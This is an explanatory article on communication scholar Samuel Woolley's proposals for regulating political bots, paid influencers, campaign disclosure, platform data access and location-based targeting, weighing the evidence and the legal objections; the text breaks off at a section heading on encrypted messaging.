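# Samuel Woolley's policy positions on regulating bots, platforms and AI-driven propaganda

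## Who is Samuel Woolley, and what does he want regulated?

Samuel Woolley is an American communication scholar who studies how governments, campaigns and private individuals use social media, especially automated accounts, to manipulate public opinion. He holds an endowed chair in disinformation studies at the University of Pittsburgh. Since the 2016 US presidential election, he has also written regularly about what the law should require of the people who run such accounts and the companies that host them.

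Woolley has called for more openness about who is behind automated political accounts and paid political posts, for closer scrutiny of campaigns that use location data to target voters, and for independent researchers to have access to platform data. More recently, he has turned to generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video on request) and has argued that companies' promises to police its political uses will not be enough. His co-authors on much of this work include Philip Howard, his doctoral adviser, and Inga Trauthig, a colleague from his years in Texas.

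### Career, funders and official audiences

Woolley began a doctorate at the University of Washington in 2013, after working as an organizing fellow on an Obama campaign. In Frontline's *Sam Woolley*, a 2018 interview for the PBS documentary series, he recalled noticing suspect accounts during that campaign, and again during the Arab Spring and Occupy Wall Street. At first he thought their owners might only want to sell things. He took the question to Howard, and the two built a research project on political bots with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Woolley's *Academic Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists the sum as $218,825.

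Woolley co-founded the Computational Propaganda Project at the Oxford Internet Institute and was its research director from 2015 to 2017. The project had a budget of about €2 million over five years from the European Research Council and the Ford Foundation. In 2016-17 he also held a $50,000 fellowship at Jigsaw, a Google unit, to study government-sponsored online hate mobs and bots. He then founded a lab at the Institute for the Future, a think tank in Palo Alto, California. In 2019 he moved to the University of Texas at Austin, where his Propaganda Research Lab studied encrypted messaging apps, paid influencers and location data. He has been at the University of Pittsburgh since 2024.

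Private foundations have paid for most of his research since Oxford. The largest sums for research he directed came from the Open Society Foundations, George Soros's philanthropic network (five grants between 2018 and 2024, totaling $900,000), and Omidyar Network, set up by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar (two grants, totaling $685,000). The Knight, Hewlett, Ford and Miami foundations have also contributed. His backers have interests on more than one side of the argument. Open Society and Omidyar also fund advocacy on technology policy, while Google, another backer, owns YouTube, one of the platforms Woolley wants to hold to account.

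Woolley spoke to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, in 2017, 2018 and 2022, and to the National Security Council in 2022. He has also spoken to the State Department's advisory commission on public diplomacy, the British Foreign Office and Home Office, and the United Nations' communications office. In 2022 he testified before a House subcommittee on elections. The University of Pittsburgh's profile, *Samuel Woolley*, also lists members of NATO and of the EU and UK parliaments among his audiences.

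### The vocabulary

Woolley and Howard coined the term computational propaganda. In 2016 they formally defined it as an assemblage of platforms, autonomous software and big data used to influence public opinion. Woolley later defined it more plainly as the use of automation, algorithms and AI to manipulate public opinion over social media. He told the editor Justin Hendrix in an interview that he prefers "propaganda" to "disinformation" because he is interested in power, intent and who is behind a message (Hendrix (2023), in *Samuel Woolley on Manufacturing Consensus*). This preference has a practical side, because a rule about hidden automation or hidden payment does not require anyone to decide whether a post is true.

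A political bot is an automated social media account built to influence public opinion, often while posing as a person. In his 2020 review chapter *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley gave "sock puppets" as another name for political bots, but by 2023 he was using the term for fake accounts that humans run. The difference matters for legislation because a law that makes bots identify themselves would not cover people posting under false names. The chapter cites the researchers Robert Gorwa and Douglas Guilbeault, who blame this kind of ambiguity for much of the confusion in bot policy.

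Astroturfing means faking grassroots support, and it is much older than social media. "Manufacturing consensus" is Woolley's term for a closely related practice, creating the illusion that a person or idea has wide support. The phrase echoes Walter Lippmann's "manufacture of consent", which Edward Herman and Noam Chomsky later took up in their study of the American press. Woolley's version also involves the press, because bots inflate the numbers and news coverage then reinforces the impression of popularity.

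### How bots create false popularity

Woolley begins his explanation of the harm with how cheaply one person can run many bots. He usually gives the example of one person with 10,000. His own project's interviews with bot makers support a smaller figure for a single operator. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Resource for Understanding Political Bots* (2016) describes hundreds of Twitter accounts per person, though anyone with money could buy more.

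A few hundred bots can send a large number of messages. In April 2016, the Republican strategist Patrick Ruffini published a list of nearly 500 apparently automated accounts that were attacking Senator Ted Cruz and supporting Donald Trump. Woolley and Guilbeault (2017) report in *Computational Propaganda in the United States of America* that Ruffini counted nearly 2 million tweets from these accounts in a month, or around 130 a day each. Some of the accounts urged voters to report Cruz's automated phone calls to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone calls. In May 2016, a Republican National Committee employee told Woolley that the bots themselves "aren't illegal".

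Most of the accounts on Ruffini's list had no followers to persuade, but their posts and retweets still add to the totals that platforms use to pick trending topics. In Woolley's account, which he grants is simplified, platforms count views, clicks, likes and shares, and a burst of automated activity counts the same as a burst of public interest. The platform then shows the topic to everyone as popular. Woolley puts great weight on this step. In *The Internet Broke Democracy. To Fix It, Design for Human Rights* (2020), he told the Texas Observer that the fake accounts themselves mostly do not trick people, who respond instead to "a trend bots created and a technology firm legitimized". If that is right, a rule aimed only at bot operators would leave the company's part in the deception unregulated.

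Propagandists also target journalists and politicians, because both use social media to find stories and gauge the public mood. An American who had worked for several political campaigns told Woolley that the aim was to drive so much traffic around an issue that reporters could not resist covering it. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, bots and sock puppets pushed the false claim that David Hogg, a student who survived it, was a "crisis actor". The claim reached the top of YouTube's trending list, and news outlets then picked it up. Woolley also describes the 2010 Senate race in Massachusetts, where Tea Party activists used bots to accuse the Democratic candidate, Martha Coakley, of being anti-Catholic. Ordinary users and influencers repeated the charge, and then newspapers wrote about it.

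In the last step, real people believe the popularity is genuine and join in, which Woolley calls a bandwagon effect. His standard example is Trump, who in 2016 cited follower counts and online polls as proof that he was winning. In the book extract that accompanies The Economist's *Digital disinformation is destroying society but we can fight back* (2020), Woolley writes that millions of those followers were fake, but that the inflated figures attracted real voters and made reporters take Trump more seriously.

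Bots can also discourage people from speaking. Operators use them to flood a hashtag with junk so that activists cannot use it to organise, or to send a reporter thousands of abusive messages until the reporter leaves the site. Woolley and his colleagues found examples in several countries, including Mexico and Turkey, and he thinks the main purpose in some of them was to scare people out of the conversation.

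The evidence for this chain is stronger at the start than at the end. Woolley and Guilbeault collected about 17 million tweets from 1.8 million users between 1 and 11 November 2016, ran the accounts through BotOrNot, a program that estimates how likely an account is to be automated, and mapped who retweeted whom. They found that accounts classified as bots had reached the core of the network and that humans were retweeting them. The classification was rough, because they labelled any account that scored above 0.5 as a bot, and they warn that organisations' accounts, such as @BarackObama, often scored that high. The program also could not score accounts that had disappeared before the analysis, as bots often do. Platform companies attacked his team's bot-detection methods, and Woolley conceded to Frontline that the criticism was probably correct in some ways.

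Even a perfect classifier would have shown only that bots were well placed to spread messages. The 2017 paper says at one point that the illusion "theoretically" wins real supporters. The 2020 book states the bandwagon among voters as fact, a change the network study does not justify.

### People behind the bots, and bots worth keeping

Woolley holds people responsible for manipulation, whatever tools they use. "There are always people behind technologies," he told the Texas Observer, meaning both the operators who deploy bots and the engineers and executives who design ranking systems. It follows that regulators should look for whoever pays for bots, deploys them or profits from them, and should not treat automation as an offence in itself. Rules covering only official campaigns would not be enough if, as Woolley and Guilbeault suspect, bots built by ordinary citizens accounted for most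 of the propaganda in 2016.

A law that holds a person responsible for a bot achieves little if nobody can find that person, and an operator in St Petersburg can appear to be in Florida. This is one reason Woolley keeps returning to the platforms, which hold the account data. More autonomous software might also weaken the premise that a person is responsible for what a bot does, and he has acknowledged that bots sometimes do things their makers did not expect. The premise seems safe enough for now. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, find no clear evidence that fully autonomous groups of AI agents are running influence operations at scale, although they expect the components to become cheaper and easier to obtain.

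Woolley also believes that some bots are good for democracy. Programmers have built bots that announce on Twitter when politicians edit Wikipedia pages. The *Los Angeles Times*'s Quake Bot automatically writes and posts earthquake reports. During the 2016 Spanish election, Politibot sent readers relevant news over Telegram, and more than 70 per cent of its users said they were satisfied. Groups in Mexico and Ukraine have used bots to detect and expose malicious ones. Woolley praised this approach to *The Economist* but warned against fighting "noise with more noise".

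A ban on automated political speech would remove all of these along with the fake crowds. Concealment is a better dividing line, because a bot that reports Wikipedia edits still works when it is labelled as a bot, while a fake supporter does not. Woolley drew a similar line when Frontline asked him how propaganda differs from advertising. He said that a harsh television commercial is at least recognisable as a commercial, and that manipulation is worse when it is anonymous and automated.

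### What interviews with propagandists can show

Woolley trained in anthropology, and his main method is to spend time with the people who make and spread propaganda and ask them how and why they do it. "I don't crunch numbers," he told Frontline. He did fieldwork on the 2016 election from February until after the vote in November. He canvassed for Bernie Sanders in New York and made calls for Hillary Clinton in Detroit. The Trump headquarters turned him away twice. He also attended a sparsely attended meeting where Cambridge Analytica, then a little-known firm working for Cruz, explained its "behavioural analytics". His doctoral dissertation, *Manufacturing Consensus*, is based on this fieldwork and covers campaigns, journalists and what he calls digital constituents.

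At first, Woolley needed months to get people to talk. One or two bot makers then introduced him to others, and before 2016 many were proud of their work and happy to show it off. Later he used LinkedIn to find former campaign staff. He also interviewed people imprisoned for the kind of manipulation he studies and former platform employees with regrets. He admits that all these sources have drawbacks. Some boasted, and people who sell influence have a reason to exaggerate what it can do.

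Regulators can still learn things from the interviews that a data set of tweets cannot show. The Republican employee who called bots legal also called them "a common tactic" in presidential and lesser campaigns. Another operative said that political marketers could get away with anything online because the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces campaign finance law, had chosen to leave online speech alone. Such statements are good evidence of what practitioners do and what they believe the rules allow. Woolley drew on this kind of evidence in a 2018 paper on election law, in his studies of paid influencers, and in interviews about generative AI during the 2024 campaign.

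They are poor evidence of effects. The same Republican employee thought bots were a waste of money and said that "likes and retweets don't equal votes". Woolley and Guilbeault call it a straw man to dismiss bots because online activity has no direct link to votes, and they prefer to ask whether bots can alter the flow of political information. That is a fair question, but showing that bots can do this would not settle whether they affect votes, which is the issue she raised. In his 2020 review, Woolley described the research showing large offline effects as "slim" and cited studies that found little or no influence on people's understanding of politics. He told The Economist the same year that effects on voting are difficult to measure.

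By 2023 he had gone further. He told Hendrix that whether propaganda changed a vote or elected a president is the wrong question, and that anonymity and automation make it unanswerable. He would instead look at particular groups, such as journalists and activists in Turkey, Libya or Myanmar whom coordinated abuse has driven offline or into poor mental health. This harm is easier to document. It is a strong reason to act against organised harassment, but a weaker reason to regulate inflated follower counts, where the supposed victim is the whole electorate.

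Newer research has not closed the gap. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but leaves open whether they change public opinion. A Clemson University study, presented by Jackson and Hendrix (2026) in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, tests something closer to the middle of Woolley's chain. The researchers followed fabricated Russian stories about the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, through social media and into Google searches. They measured what people talk about and look up, regardless of what they end up believing. The bot makers of 2016 told Woolley they wanted this kind of attention.

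## Should bots, paid influencers and political advertisers have to identify themselves?

In autumn 2017, while congressional committees were investigating Russian activity on social media, Woolley and his Oxford colleague Nick Monaco wrote about bot regulation in the Ripon Forum, a magazine from a Republican policy group. They argued that legislators should prohibit particular malicious uses of bots and leave the technology alone. They pointed out that bots account for slightly more than half of internet traffic and that search engines and Wikipedia depend on them. A blanket ban would also take away software that journalists and civil society groups use to search large datasets.

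Woolley and Monaco said little about which uses to prohibit, giving only two examples: drowning out protest hashtags and "driving political messages". Flooding a hashtag is a recognisable abuse, but almost every political bot drives political messages, including those Woolley approves of. They proposed a commission to bring together researchers, companies and policymakers, but did not draft a law. They also warned against "heavy-handed public policy" of the kind then under discussion in Brazil and Germany. Woolley later softened his view of Germany, telling the Texas Observer in 2020 that Americans might look there for ideas.

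### Why campaign finance law barely reaches bots

Howard, Woolley and Calo (2018), in *Algorithms, bots, and political communication in the US 2016 election*, examined whether existing federal election rules apply to political bots and concluded that most bot activity is not covered by them.

They first distinguish contributions from expenditures. A voter who gives money to a candidate makes a contribution, while one who buys her own television advertisement for him makes an expenditure. The Supreme Court holds that the First Amendment protects political spending, so the government needs a sufficiently important reason to restrict it. The Court has accepted only two: telling voters who pays for election messages, and preventing corruption, which it defines narrowly as the exchange of money for favours.

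The interest in informing voters can justify disclosure rules but little else. Preventing corruption can justify limits on contributions, because a candidate who accepts money may owe the donor something. The Supreme Court assumes that independent spending creates no such debt, so Congress can hardly limit it. This gives Woolley a practical reason to prefer disclosure, since a requirement to say who paid for bots might survive in court, while a cap on what a supporter may spend on them would probably fail.

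The law makes an exception for coordination and treats spending that a supporter plans with a candidate as a contribution. Bots make coordination harder to detect, because accounts belonging to a campaign, an outside group and an unconnected enthusiast can all push the same message at once. In 2016 Trump supporters and accounts run by the Russian government often shared the same stories about Hillary Clinton. Howard and colleagues thought that outsiders could hardly prove coordination without the platforms' help, and that the companies showed little interest in helping. They went too far in adding that coordination with a foreign government would be treason, which the US Constitution limits to waging war on the country or aiding its enemies.

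Bots could also break the rules on solicitation, which cover asking for money or anything else of value, even implicitly. Some political action committees may ask only their own executives, shareholders and those people's relatives. Others may ask the general public but not foreign nationals or federal contractors. A bot that replies to everyone who uses a hashtag cannot screen out the people a committee may not ask. The problem was largely hypothetical, since the authors knew of no major politician who had admitted to raising money through bots.

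The disclaimer rules did have a gap. If a campaign paid for an expensive video and showed it on television, the video had to carry a notice saying who paid. If the campaign uploaded the same video to YouTube and a bot posted the link on Twitter, the video needed no notice, because nobody had paid to place it there. Since 2006 the FEC had left internet messages out of its definition of a "public communication" unless someone paid to put them on another person's website, and the cost of making the video did not count as such a payment.

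The disclaimer rules can look arbitrary, since a political committee that sends more than 500 similar emails must include a disclaimer, while a network of bots can post the same link thousands of times without one. The legal reason is that disclaimers serve voters' interest in knowing who spends money on elections, which is narrower than an interest in knowing who is speaking. Howard and colleagues accept that this interest is weaker when a message costs nothing to distribute, but they object that the exemption also covers messages that cost a great deal to produce. Their argument works for an expensive video but not for a volunteer's homemade bot, and the FEC exempts unpaid online activity by individuals anyway.

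The FEC has since revised its definition twice. FEC's *Commission adopts final rule on internet communications disclaimers* (2022) describes a change that took effect in March 2023, more than eleven years after the agency first asked for comments. The change extended the rules to messages placed for a fee on apps, devices and advertising platforms, and the agency made clear that it meant to regulate only paid placements. Viewers must be able to read the disclaimer without clicking, and in a video it must stay on screen for at least four seconds. If a full disclaimer would fill more than a quarter of the advertisement, the sponsor may name itself briefly and link to the rest.

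Another revision, FEC's *Technological Modernization* (2024), took effect on 1 March 2024 and extended the disclaimer requirement to messages "promoted for a fee". Covington's *Despite Political Divide, FEC Found Common Ground in '24* (2025) explains this phrase as covering payments to a website or platform to boost content. A campaign therefore needs a disclaimer if it pays YouTube to promote its video, but still does not need one if it uploads the video for free and lets bots spread the link. Paying the bots' operator would not seem to change this, because the operator is not the platform.

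### Bot disclosure bills and California's law

After the 2018 midterm elections, Woolley pressed for new legislation. That December, he and Ann Ravel, a former chair of the FEC, called in the Guardian for policies to prevent "digital deception". They also wrote a report with Hamsini Sridharan of MapLight, a nonprofit that tracks money in politics. The report, MapLight's *Principles and Policies to Counter Deceptive Digital Politics*, contains more than 30 proposals, including better disclosure on online political advertisements and a new government authority to investigate who really funds digital political activity. This authority would address a weakness of disclaimers, which can name a committee that few voters have heard of.

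In a 2020 interview with the Texas Observer, Woolley praised Senators Mark Warner and Dianne Feinstein for working on "sensible regulation", though he did not endorse a particular bill. Warner had introduced the Honest Ads Act in October 2017 with Amy Klobuchar and John McCain. The act would have made internet companies disclose who was buying political advertisements, according to the California Law Review article *Regulating the Most Accessible Marketplace of Ideas in History*. Feinstein's Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act of 2019 covered any program "intended to impersonate or replicate human activity online" and left the US Federal Trade Commission to write a definition broad enough for future technology. Congress passed neither bill.

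California passed a bot disclosure law that took effect on 1 July 2019. It covers accounts on platforms with at least 10 million monthly US visitors if "all or substantially all" of the account's posts or actions do not come from a person. An operator breaks the law by using such an account with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, for the purpose of knowingly deceiving that person about the content of the message, in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. An operator who discloses that the account is a bot does not break the law.

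Woolley told the Observer that California and Washington were "moving toward banning" malicious bots. California's law had by then been in force for about six months, and it prohibits hiding that an account is a bot. That is close to what he and Monaco had asked for in 2017, yet it may miss the harm he worries about most, false popularity. A thousand bots that repeat a candidate's accurate statement deceive people about how many supporters the candidate has, but perhaps not about the content of the message. Jamie Lee Williams, in a 2019 essay on bot labelling for the Knight First Amendment Institute, found it unclear whether the statute contains one intent requirement or two. If prosecutors must prove both, bots that only inflate numbers could escape the law. Bots that lobby a legislator over a bill or harass a reporter could also escape it, since neither activity is aimed at a sale or a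 vote in an election.

### The case against bot labels

Calo, Woolley's co-author in 2018, later wrote one of the main critiques of bot disclosure laws, *Regulating Bot Speech*, with Lamo. They grant that a label does not censor a message or identify the person behind it, but they urge caution because they think these laws are poorly suited to their stated goals, could unmask anonymous speakers during enforcement, and could give companies and other governments a framework for censorship. They think protecting elections can justify labels on bots engaged in electioneering, but that other political uses would need a different justification. Williams shares many of their worries but regards California's law as a possible template because it is narrow.

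Bots are hard to define. A law based on automation alone would cover scheduled tweets, holiday auto-replies and the voice-to-text programs that some disabled people use to post, and Williams thought Feinstein's bill, as written, would cover them. A law that targets how automation is used avoids most of this problem, because someone who dictates a post is not deceiving anybody about being human. California's "substantially all" test adds protection, but it also lets an operator who writes enough of an account's posts by hand argue that the account is not a bot.

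The threat to anonymity is more serious. Williams expected that people whom a platform wrongly labelled as bots would have to reveal their identities to prove they were human. An early version of California's bill would have given platforms 72 hours to decide whether an account reported by users was a bot. Companies rarely resist copyright complaints under a similar system, and hostile users already abuse reporting tools to silence activists, including Black Lives Matter campaigners and democracy advocates in Vietnam. Legislators removed the provision before passing the bill.

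Regulating specific uses of bots does not protect anonymity and may threaten it more. Investigators can sometimes tell from an account's behaviour whether it is automated, but they usually have to find its owner to show that the owner meant to deceive. A court order against one suspect threatens anonymity less than identity checks on everyone a platform suspects. Even so, under Woolley's proposals, an authority that traces political funding would sometimes expose people with good reasons to stay anonymous. Williams lists journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence among those who rely on anonymity for their safety.

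Woolley and Monaco's approach works best for harmless automation. Poets, satirists and researchers also use bots, and some of their work depends on leaving readers unsure whether a person is writing. A label could spoil the effect, and on a platform that bans bots it could get the account deleted. A law limited to deceptive attempts to make a sale or influence a vote spares nearly all of these users. Legislators would, however, need a tighter definition of malicious use than the one in the 2017 article, which could cover @staywokebot because that bot drives political messages. Black Lives Matter activists built it to draw attention to racial injustice and police misconduct, and Howard and colleagues cite it as an example of automated social criticism.

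Labels may also do little good. Foreign operators beyond the reach of US courts can ignore the law, and people can exploit ranking algorithms without bots. Williams hoped the law would have more effect on domestic businesses and campaigns, which might become more open about their bots once they could be penalized for hiding them. Woolley's interviews offer some support for this. The Republican employee who called bots legal was describing a tactic that professionals felt free to use, and professionals have more to lose than amateurs because they have employers and reputations to protect.

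### Paid influencers and mass texts

By 2020 Woolley thought propagandists were beginning to replace crude bot campaigns with appeals from people their audiences knew. *The evolution of computational propaganda* (Woolley, 2020) drew on more than 80 interviews that his Texas team conducted over the previous year with data brokers, political consultants, digital marketers and party technology staff. Most of the interviewees were in the United States, with several in Brazil, India and Mexico. Many of the Americans described paying people with small followings to post partisan material, some of it false. Woolley called people with fewer than 25,000 followers "micro-influencers" and those with fewer than 10,000 "nano-influencers".

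The paid influencers included teachers, religious leaders and small business owners. Those who paid them valued them because they were well known locally, often in swing states, and so seemed more likely to change minds. Many did not clearly tell their followers they were being paid. One group said it managed more than three million small influencers during the 2020 election, though it may have been exaggerating.

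The evidence that the practice exists is firmer. *Comments on Technological Modernization REG 2013-01*, which researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy sent to the FEC in 2023, cites the Texas team's finding that Turning Point USA, a conservative group, paid users to spread false claims about Covid and early voting. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report on NextGen America, which campaigns among young people. The group planned to reach nearly 277,000 people through 19 Instagram accounts and was willing to pay $750 a post.

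Woolley also wanted stricter disclosure for peer-to-peer texting, in which a campaign app gives supporters messages to send to friends and relatives. US telephone law restricts automated texts, but because a supporter presses "send" on each message, the campaign can argue that a human sent it, even though software did nearly everything else. Unlike with a bot, the recipient knows the sender but may not realise that a campaign wrote the words. A rule could require the text to name the campaign. It would make sense to hold the campaign or the app company responsible, since enforcing the rule against volunteers would mean policing messages between relatives.

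In late 2022, the FEC asked whether its rules should cover content "promoted for a fee". Woolley and Martin Riedl, a researcher in his lab, urged it to act on paid political influencers in The Hill's *Will the FEC finally rein in political influencers on social media?* (2023). They pointed out that influencers had to disclose payment for commercial endorsements but not for political ones. The FTC had stepped in when influencers promoted a tea company, Teami, without revealing their connection to it, and Kim Kardashian had paid the Securities and Exchange Commission $1 million after promoting a cryptocurrency investment without disclosing her $250,000 fee.

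Political speech has stronger constitutional protection than tea advertising, so the comparison does not settle the matter. But a duty to disclose paid posts fits the Supreme Court's reasoning better than a duty to label bots, because a campaign has spent money and voters have a recognised interest in knowing the source. Opponents of the FEC proposal argued that it was too broad and would discourage speech. Riedl and Woolley wanted the agency to go further and consider influencers who use bots to boost their own posts.

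Riedl and Woolley found that campaigns recruit influencers most successfully when the influencers already believe in the cause, so the views they are paid to express may often be sincere. This complicates the argument for disclosure in Tech Policy Press' *The Federal Election Commission's Dark Money Loophole* that viewers cannot tell a creator's authentic views from those an interest group has paid for. Followers still have reason to want to know about the money, which can affect how often someone posts and what they leave out.

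In December 2023, the FEC published a draft rule that requires a disclaimer on a post if someone pays the platform to boost it, but not if a campaign only pays the influencer to post it. Axios' *FEC signals it will not regulate political social media influencers* (2023) quoted Riedl and Woolley's article as the case for disclosure. It also quoted Sean Cooksey, a Republican commissioner, who called the decision "a win for free speech on the internet". The agency adopted the rule a week later. Campaigns must still report their spending to the FEC, but followers will see a notice only if the influencer adds one or the platform requires one, and platforms enforce their own rules unevenly.

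Reformers were still trying to change this in 2026. The Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter campaign finance rules, has petitioned the FEC to address paid influencers, as it explains in *Campaign Finance Regulations Must Address Influencers and Streaming Platforms to Protect Voters*. In Congress, Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, has proposed disclaimers on paid political posts. He told NOTUS, in *Influencers Embrace Push to Add Disclaimers on Paid Political Content*, that he was optimistic about Republican support.

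Candidates have meanwhile turned to the rules on coordination. Shortly before Alabama's 2026 primaries, Representative Barry Moore, a Republican running for the Senate, filed an FEC complaint against his rival Jared Hudson, alleging that he had coordinated with eight social media accounts in a "paid or otherwise compensated" influencer campaign, NOTUS reported. That wording covers more than cash. A disclosure rule would need to as well, because campaigns can also reward influencers with merchandise or time with the candidate, as Woolley pointed out in 2020.

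## What should the law require of social media platforms?

Bot operators, influencers and campaigns all reach the public through a few companies, and Woolley has argued since 2017 that the law cannot leave those companies to police themselves. He wants them to open their data to researchers, pay for harm they have allowed and stop selling certain political advertisements. He has been less specific about the laws that would require this.

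### The case against self-regulation

In their 2017 article in the Ripon Forum, Woolley and Monaco granted that private regulation has some merit because it keeps government away from users' speech. But they objected that the pursuit of profit discourages companies from restraining themselves. Google and Facebook took 77 per cent of US digital advertising revenue and nearly all of its growth, and Woolley and Monaco thought the companies would put that revenue ahead of democratic design.

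They backed this up with events from the previous year. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had called the idea that online disinformation influenced the 2016 election "pretty crazy". They wrote that Google had stifled US criticism of its business practices abroad, though both men then held positions at Jigsaw, which was owned by Google's parent company. Facebook admitted to Russian disinformation on its network only after an outcry, and Jonathan Albright of Columbia University quickly pointed out that the company had vastly underestimated how many users it reached.

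The revenue figure shows that two companies dominated advertising, but not that they made money from propaganda. Fake accounts are bad for a business that charges advertisers to reach real people. Woolley partly conceded this in 2020, when he told the Texas Observer that companies were paying close attention because the problem was affecting their bottom line and angering investors. The events are better evidence and fit his view that companies act under outside pressure, although investors can apply some of that pressure without a new law.

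Woolley and Monaco also noted that technology companies had spent more than $150 million on lobbying in a decade. They warned of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. But capture is as much a reason to distrust regulators as companies. The commission they proposed would have been at risk too, since the companies would have had seats on it. They wanted a mixed membership because researchers lacked data and computing power, companies were naive about political harm, and policymakers often did not understand the technology. But a commission without the power to demand data would have depended on the companies' goodwill.

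Any stronger law has to deal with the platforms' own speech rights. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that selecting and ordering users' posts for a feed is expressive activity protected by the First Amendment. The case concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited platforms' power to remove posts, but the same reasoning would count against a law that forced them to demote posts. This is a difficulty for Woolley because he puts much of the blame on ranking systems.

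### Compensation, break-ups and access to data

Woolley told the Observer that the big platforms are monopolies, but he feared that politicians would break them up before holding them to account. He wanted the companies to pay "serious monetary compensation" and hand over data first, so that they could not use a break-up to escape responsibility. Two months later, he published a Wired article headlined "Social media giants should pay up for allowing misinformation".

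In the Observer interview he did not specify who should receive the money or how it would be calculated. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields platforms from most liability for what their users post, so Congress would probably have to change it first. Harm would also be hard to prove, because a court would struggle to put a dollar figure on damage to an election. A journalist driven offline by coordinated abuse could show a loss more easily. The break-up looks less likely than in 2020, because in November 2025 a federal judge rejected the government's attempt to make Meta, Facebook's parent company, sell Instagram and WhatsApp.

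The demand that platforms share data is stronger. In 2017 Woolley and Monaco complained that Twitter had deleted data that was critical to understanding how outsiders had exploited the platform. Days earlier, the company had publicly criticised independent studies for weaknesses caused by its own limits on data. When researchers see only a sample of a company's data, the company can dismiss any finding it dislikes, and nobody outside can check whether it is right. Facebook was even more closed. In *Bots and Computational Propaganda*, Woolley could cite only the company's own estimate, from a filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission, that 3 to 4 per cent of its accounts were fake.

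The main objection to making platforms preserve and share data is user privacy. People who delete a post expect it to disappear, and a duty to preserve evidence would override that expectation. Researchers can also misuse the data they collect. Cambridge Analytica got its Facebook profiles from an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, who had gathered them through a quiz app. Facebook then tightened access for outsiders, which also hurt honest researchers. A workable law has to settle who may see which data and under what safeguards. Woolley didn't specify these when he called for a "handing over of data".

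Governments can cut off research too. In December 2022, Texas Governor Greg Abbott banned TikTok from state-issued devices, and public universities then blocked it on their networks. Woolley, who was studying the app at the University of Texas, complained in Reporting Texas' *UT Bans TikTok Due to Security Concerns, But Some Professors Wary* (2023) that he was "not able to actually do" his research. That month he and his colleague Talia Stroud called for exceptions for universities in the Austin American-Statesman.

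University of Texas at Austin administrators defended the ban on security grounds. In *TikTok Blocked on University Network*, they repeated the governor's warning that TikTok gathers data on when, where and how people use the internet and offers it to the Chinese government. They said they would consider exceptions for academic research if the app ran in isolation. But Susan Benesch and Ethan Zuckerman wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *To Protect People from TikTok, Don't Ban It, Study It* that Texas had given its faculty no exceptions. A group of professors sued in July 2023. The judge seemed sceptical of the state's reasoning at a November hearing, according to The Texas Tribune's *Federal judge seems wary of Texas ban on TikTok at public universities* (2023), but he upheld the ban the following month. Woolley and Stroud had the better policy argument, because a researcher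 using TikTok on an isolated device poses little risk to a university's network.

### Protecting targeted groups

Woolley thinks platforms should give minorities particular protection. In a 2020 book extract in The Economist, he called for laws making it "more clearly illegal" for social media companies to sell advertisements that target minorities with political falsehoods. He also wanted the companies to give these groups moderated safe spaces, and to police public forums consistently instead of responding only to cases that attract press attention.

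Woolley testified before the House Administration Committee's elections subcommittee in April 2022. He said propagandists tailor their stories to a community's culture and region, The Community Voice reported, and gave the examples of Latinos in South Texas, Cuban Americans in Miami and Indian Americans in North Carolina. The Senate Intelligence Committee had already found that Russian operatives targeted no group more than African Americans in 2016, according to the St. Louis Argus.

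The Republicans on the panel did not deny that people lie to voters, but Bryan Steil argued that the answer to harmful speech is "more speech, not less" and warned against a government "truth commission" (Committee on House Administration, *Ranking Members Steil and Davis Deliver Remarks Subcommittee Elections Hearing*). Rodney Davis compared removing disinformation to censorship in Cuba and Russia. Teresa Leger Fernandez, a Democrat, replied that the Honest Ads Act only required transparency.

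Her reply defends disclosure rules but not the advertising ban Woolley proposed in 2020. Under the ban, somebody would have to decide which political advertisements were false, a judgment his disclosure proposals do not require. Platforms would also need to know which users belonged to a minority, which would give them a reason to collect or infer more data about race and religion.

A ban on lies about how to vote would be easier to defend. Another witness, Joi Chaney of the National Urban League, described a 2016 meme that told Black and Latino voters to vote by texting "Hillary" to a number. In 2023 a jury convicted Douglass Mackey, who had posted such memes on Twitter, of conspiring against voters' rights. An appeals court reversed the verdict in 2025 because prosecutors had not proved that he joined a conspiracy. A specific offence of deceiving people about voting procedures would allow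 prosecution without that proof. Woolley's ban would not cover Mackey's memes, because they were ordinary posts rather than paid advertisements.

Lawmakers could instead restrict the data that makes targeting possible. Woolley uses "geo-propaganda" to mean campaigns, lobbyists and other groups using location data to influence political discussions and decisions. The consultants his team interviewed in 2020 used geofencing, which registers phones inside a virtual boundary, and Bluetooth beacons, small transmitters that nearby phones detect. Campaigns could then learn which church people attended and how often, or whether they had gone to a party's rally without being registered with that party. Data brokers combined this information with credit records, voter rolls and social media data. Groups on both left and right used such methods to reach Latinos, African Americans, Catholics and suburban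 women, often with misleading messages.

Some consultants were using campaign apps to collect supporters' phone contacts so they could rebuild the detailed profiles that Facebook had stopped supplying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Restrictions on one platform had moved the profiling to these apps, which suggests that a rule covering only platforms would fail.

In his 2020 essay, Woolley asked what the US government could do about this "predatory" collection but did not answer the question. At the 2022 hearing, Chaney proposed a comprehensive privacy law that would limit the data companies can gather. Campaigns would object that they have always chosen which streets to canvass, and a law singling out political uses of location data would burden the speech the First Amendment protects most strongly. Limiting the collection and sale of such data for any purpose would largely avoid this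 problem and would not require anyone to judge whether a message was true.

Since October 2025, the European Union has required political advertisers to get people's explicit consent before using their personal data to target them online, and has banned profiling based on sensitive data such as ethnicity or religion. Google and Meta responded by ending political advertising in the EU. This protects minorities from targeted falsehoods, but it also deprives honest campaigns of a cheap way to reach voters.

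### Encrypted messaging

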